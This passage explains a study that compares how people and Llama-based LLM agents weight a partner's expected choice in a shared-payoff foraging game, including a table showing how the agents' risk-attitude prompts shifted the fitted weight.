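The closest comparison with people is in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which fitted the same statistical model to 764 people and 800 agents running on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Players chose among nine locations in a line. Location x gave x² points, but a predator was more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and an attack took away 10 points. Each player played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, each player predicted the partner's choice before choosing, and both ended up at the midpoint of their two choices and received the same payoff.

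For a w of zero or more, the fitted value of a location is

$$L(x) = w\,O(x) + (1-w)\,Q(x)$$

where Q is how good the location looks to the player, given what they have learned and how they feel about risk, and O is highest at the location where they expect their partner to go. The average w was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents. It was zero or negative for 22% of people and 42% of agents.

The partners share every payoff, so neither can gain at the other's expense, and this w doesn't measure how much a player values someone else's gain. Suppose a player thinks location 5 is best and expects the partner to choose 7. The selfish choice is 3, which brings the midpoint back to 5. In the statistical model, that choice corresponds to a w of −1, and ignoring the partner corresponds to a w of 0. A positive w could come from consideration, a belief that the partner understands the predator better,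 or a habit of imitation.

Because people and agents did the same task, we can compare how strongly their choices moved towards the partner's expected location. The comparison depends on an assumption about noise, because Okada and colleagues fixed the randomness of choices at the same level for everyone. The agents' choices were easier to predict, so this may have affected the estimates of w. The average also doesn't show that people responded to their partner's previous move, while agents showed no detectable response.

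The agents' instructions mattered more than the difference between agents and people. Each agent received a short description of its attitude to risk, with no mention of partners or other people. With these descriptions, the average w depended on who was paired with whom.

| Pair | Average w |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse and neutral | 0.39 |
| Two risk-takers | 0.31 |
| Risk-taker and risk-averse | 0.12 |
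| Risk-taker and neutral | 0.00 |

The agents' 0.21 is the average of these four equal-sized groups. If the researchers had used only the first kind of pair, the agents would have scored higher than people. The 800 agents were also copies of one model, so using so many makes the average for that model more precise but provides almost no information about other models.
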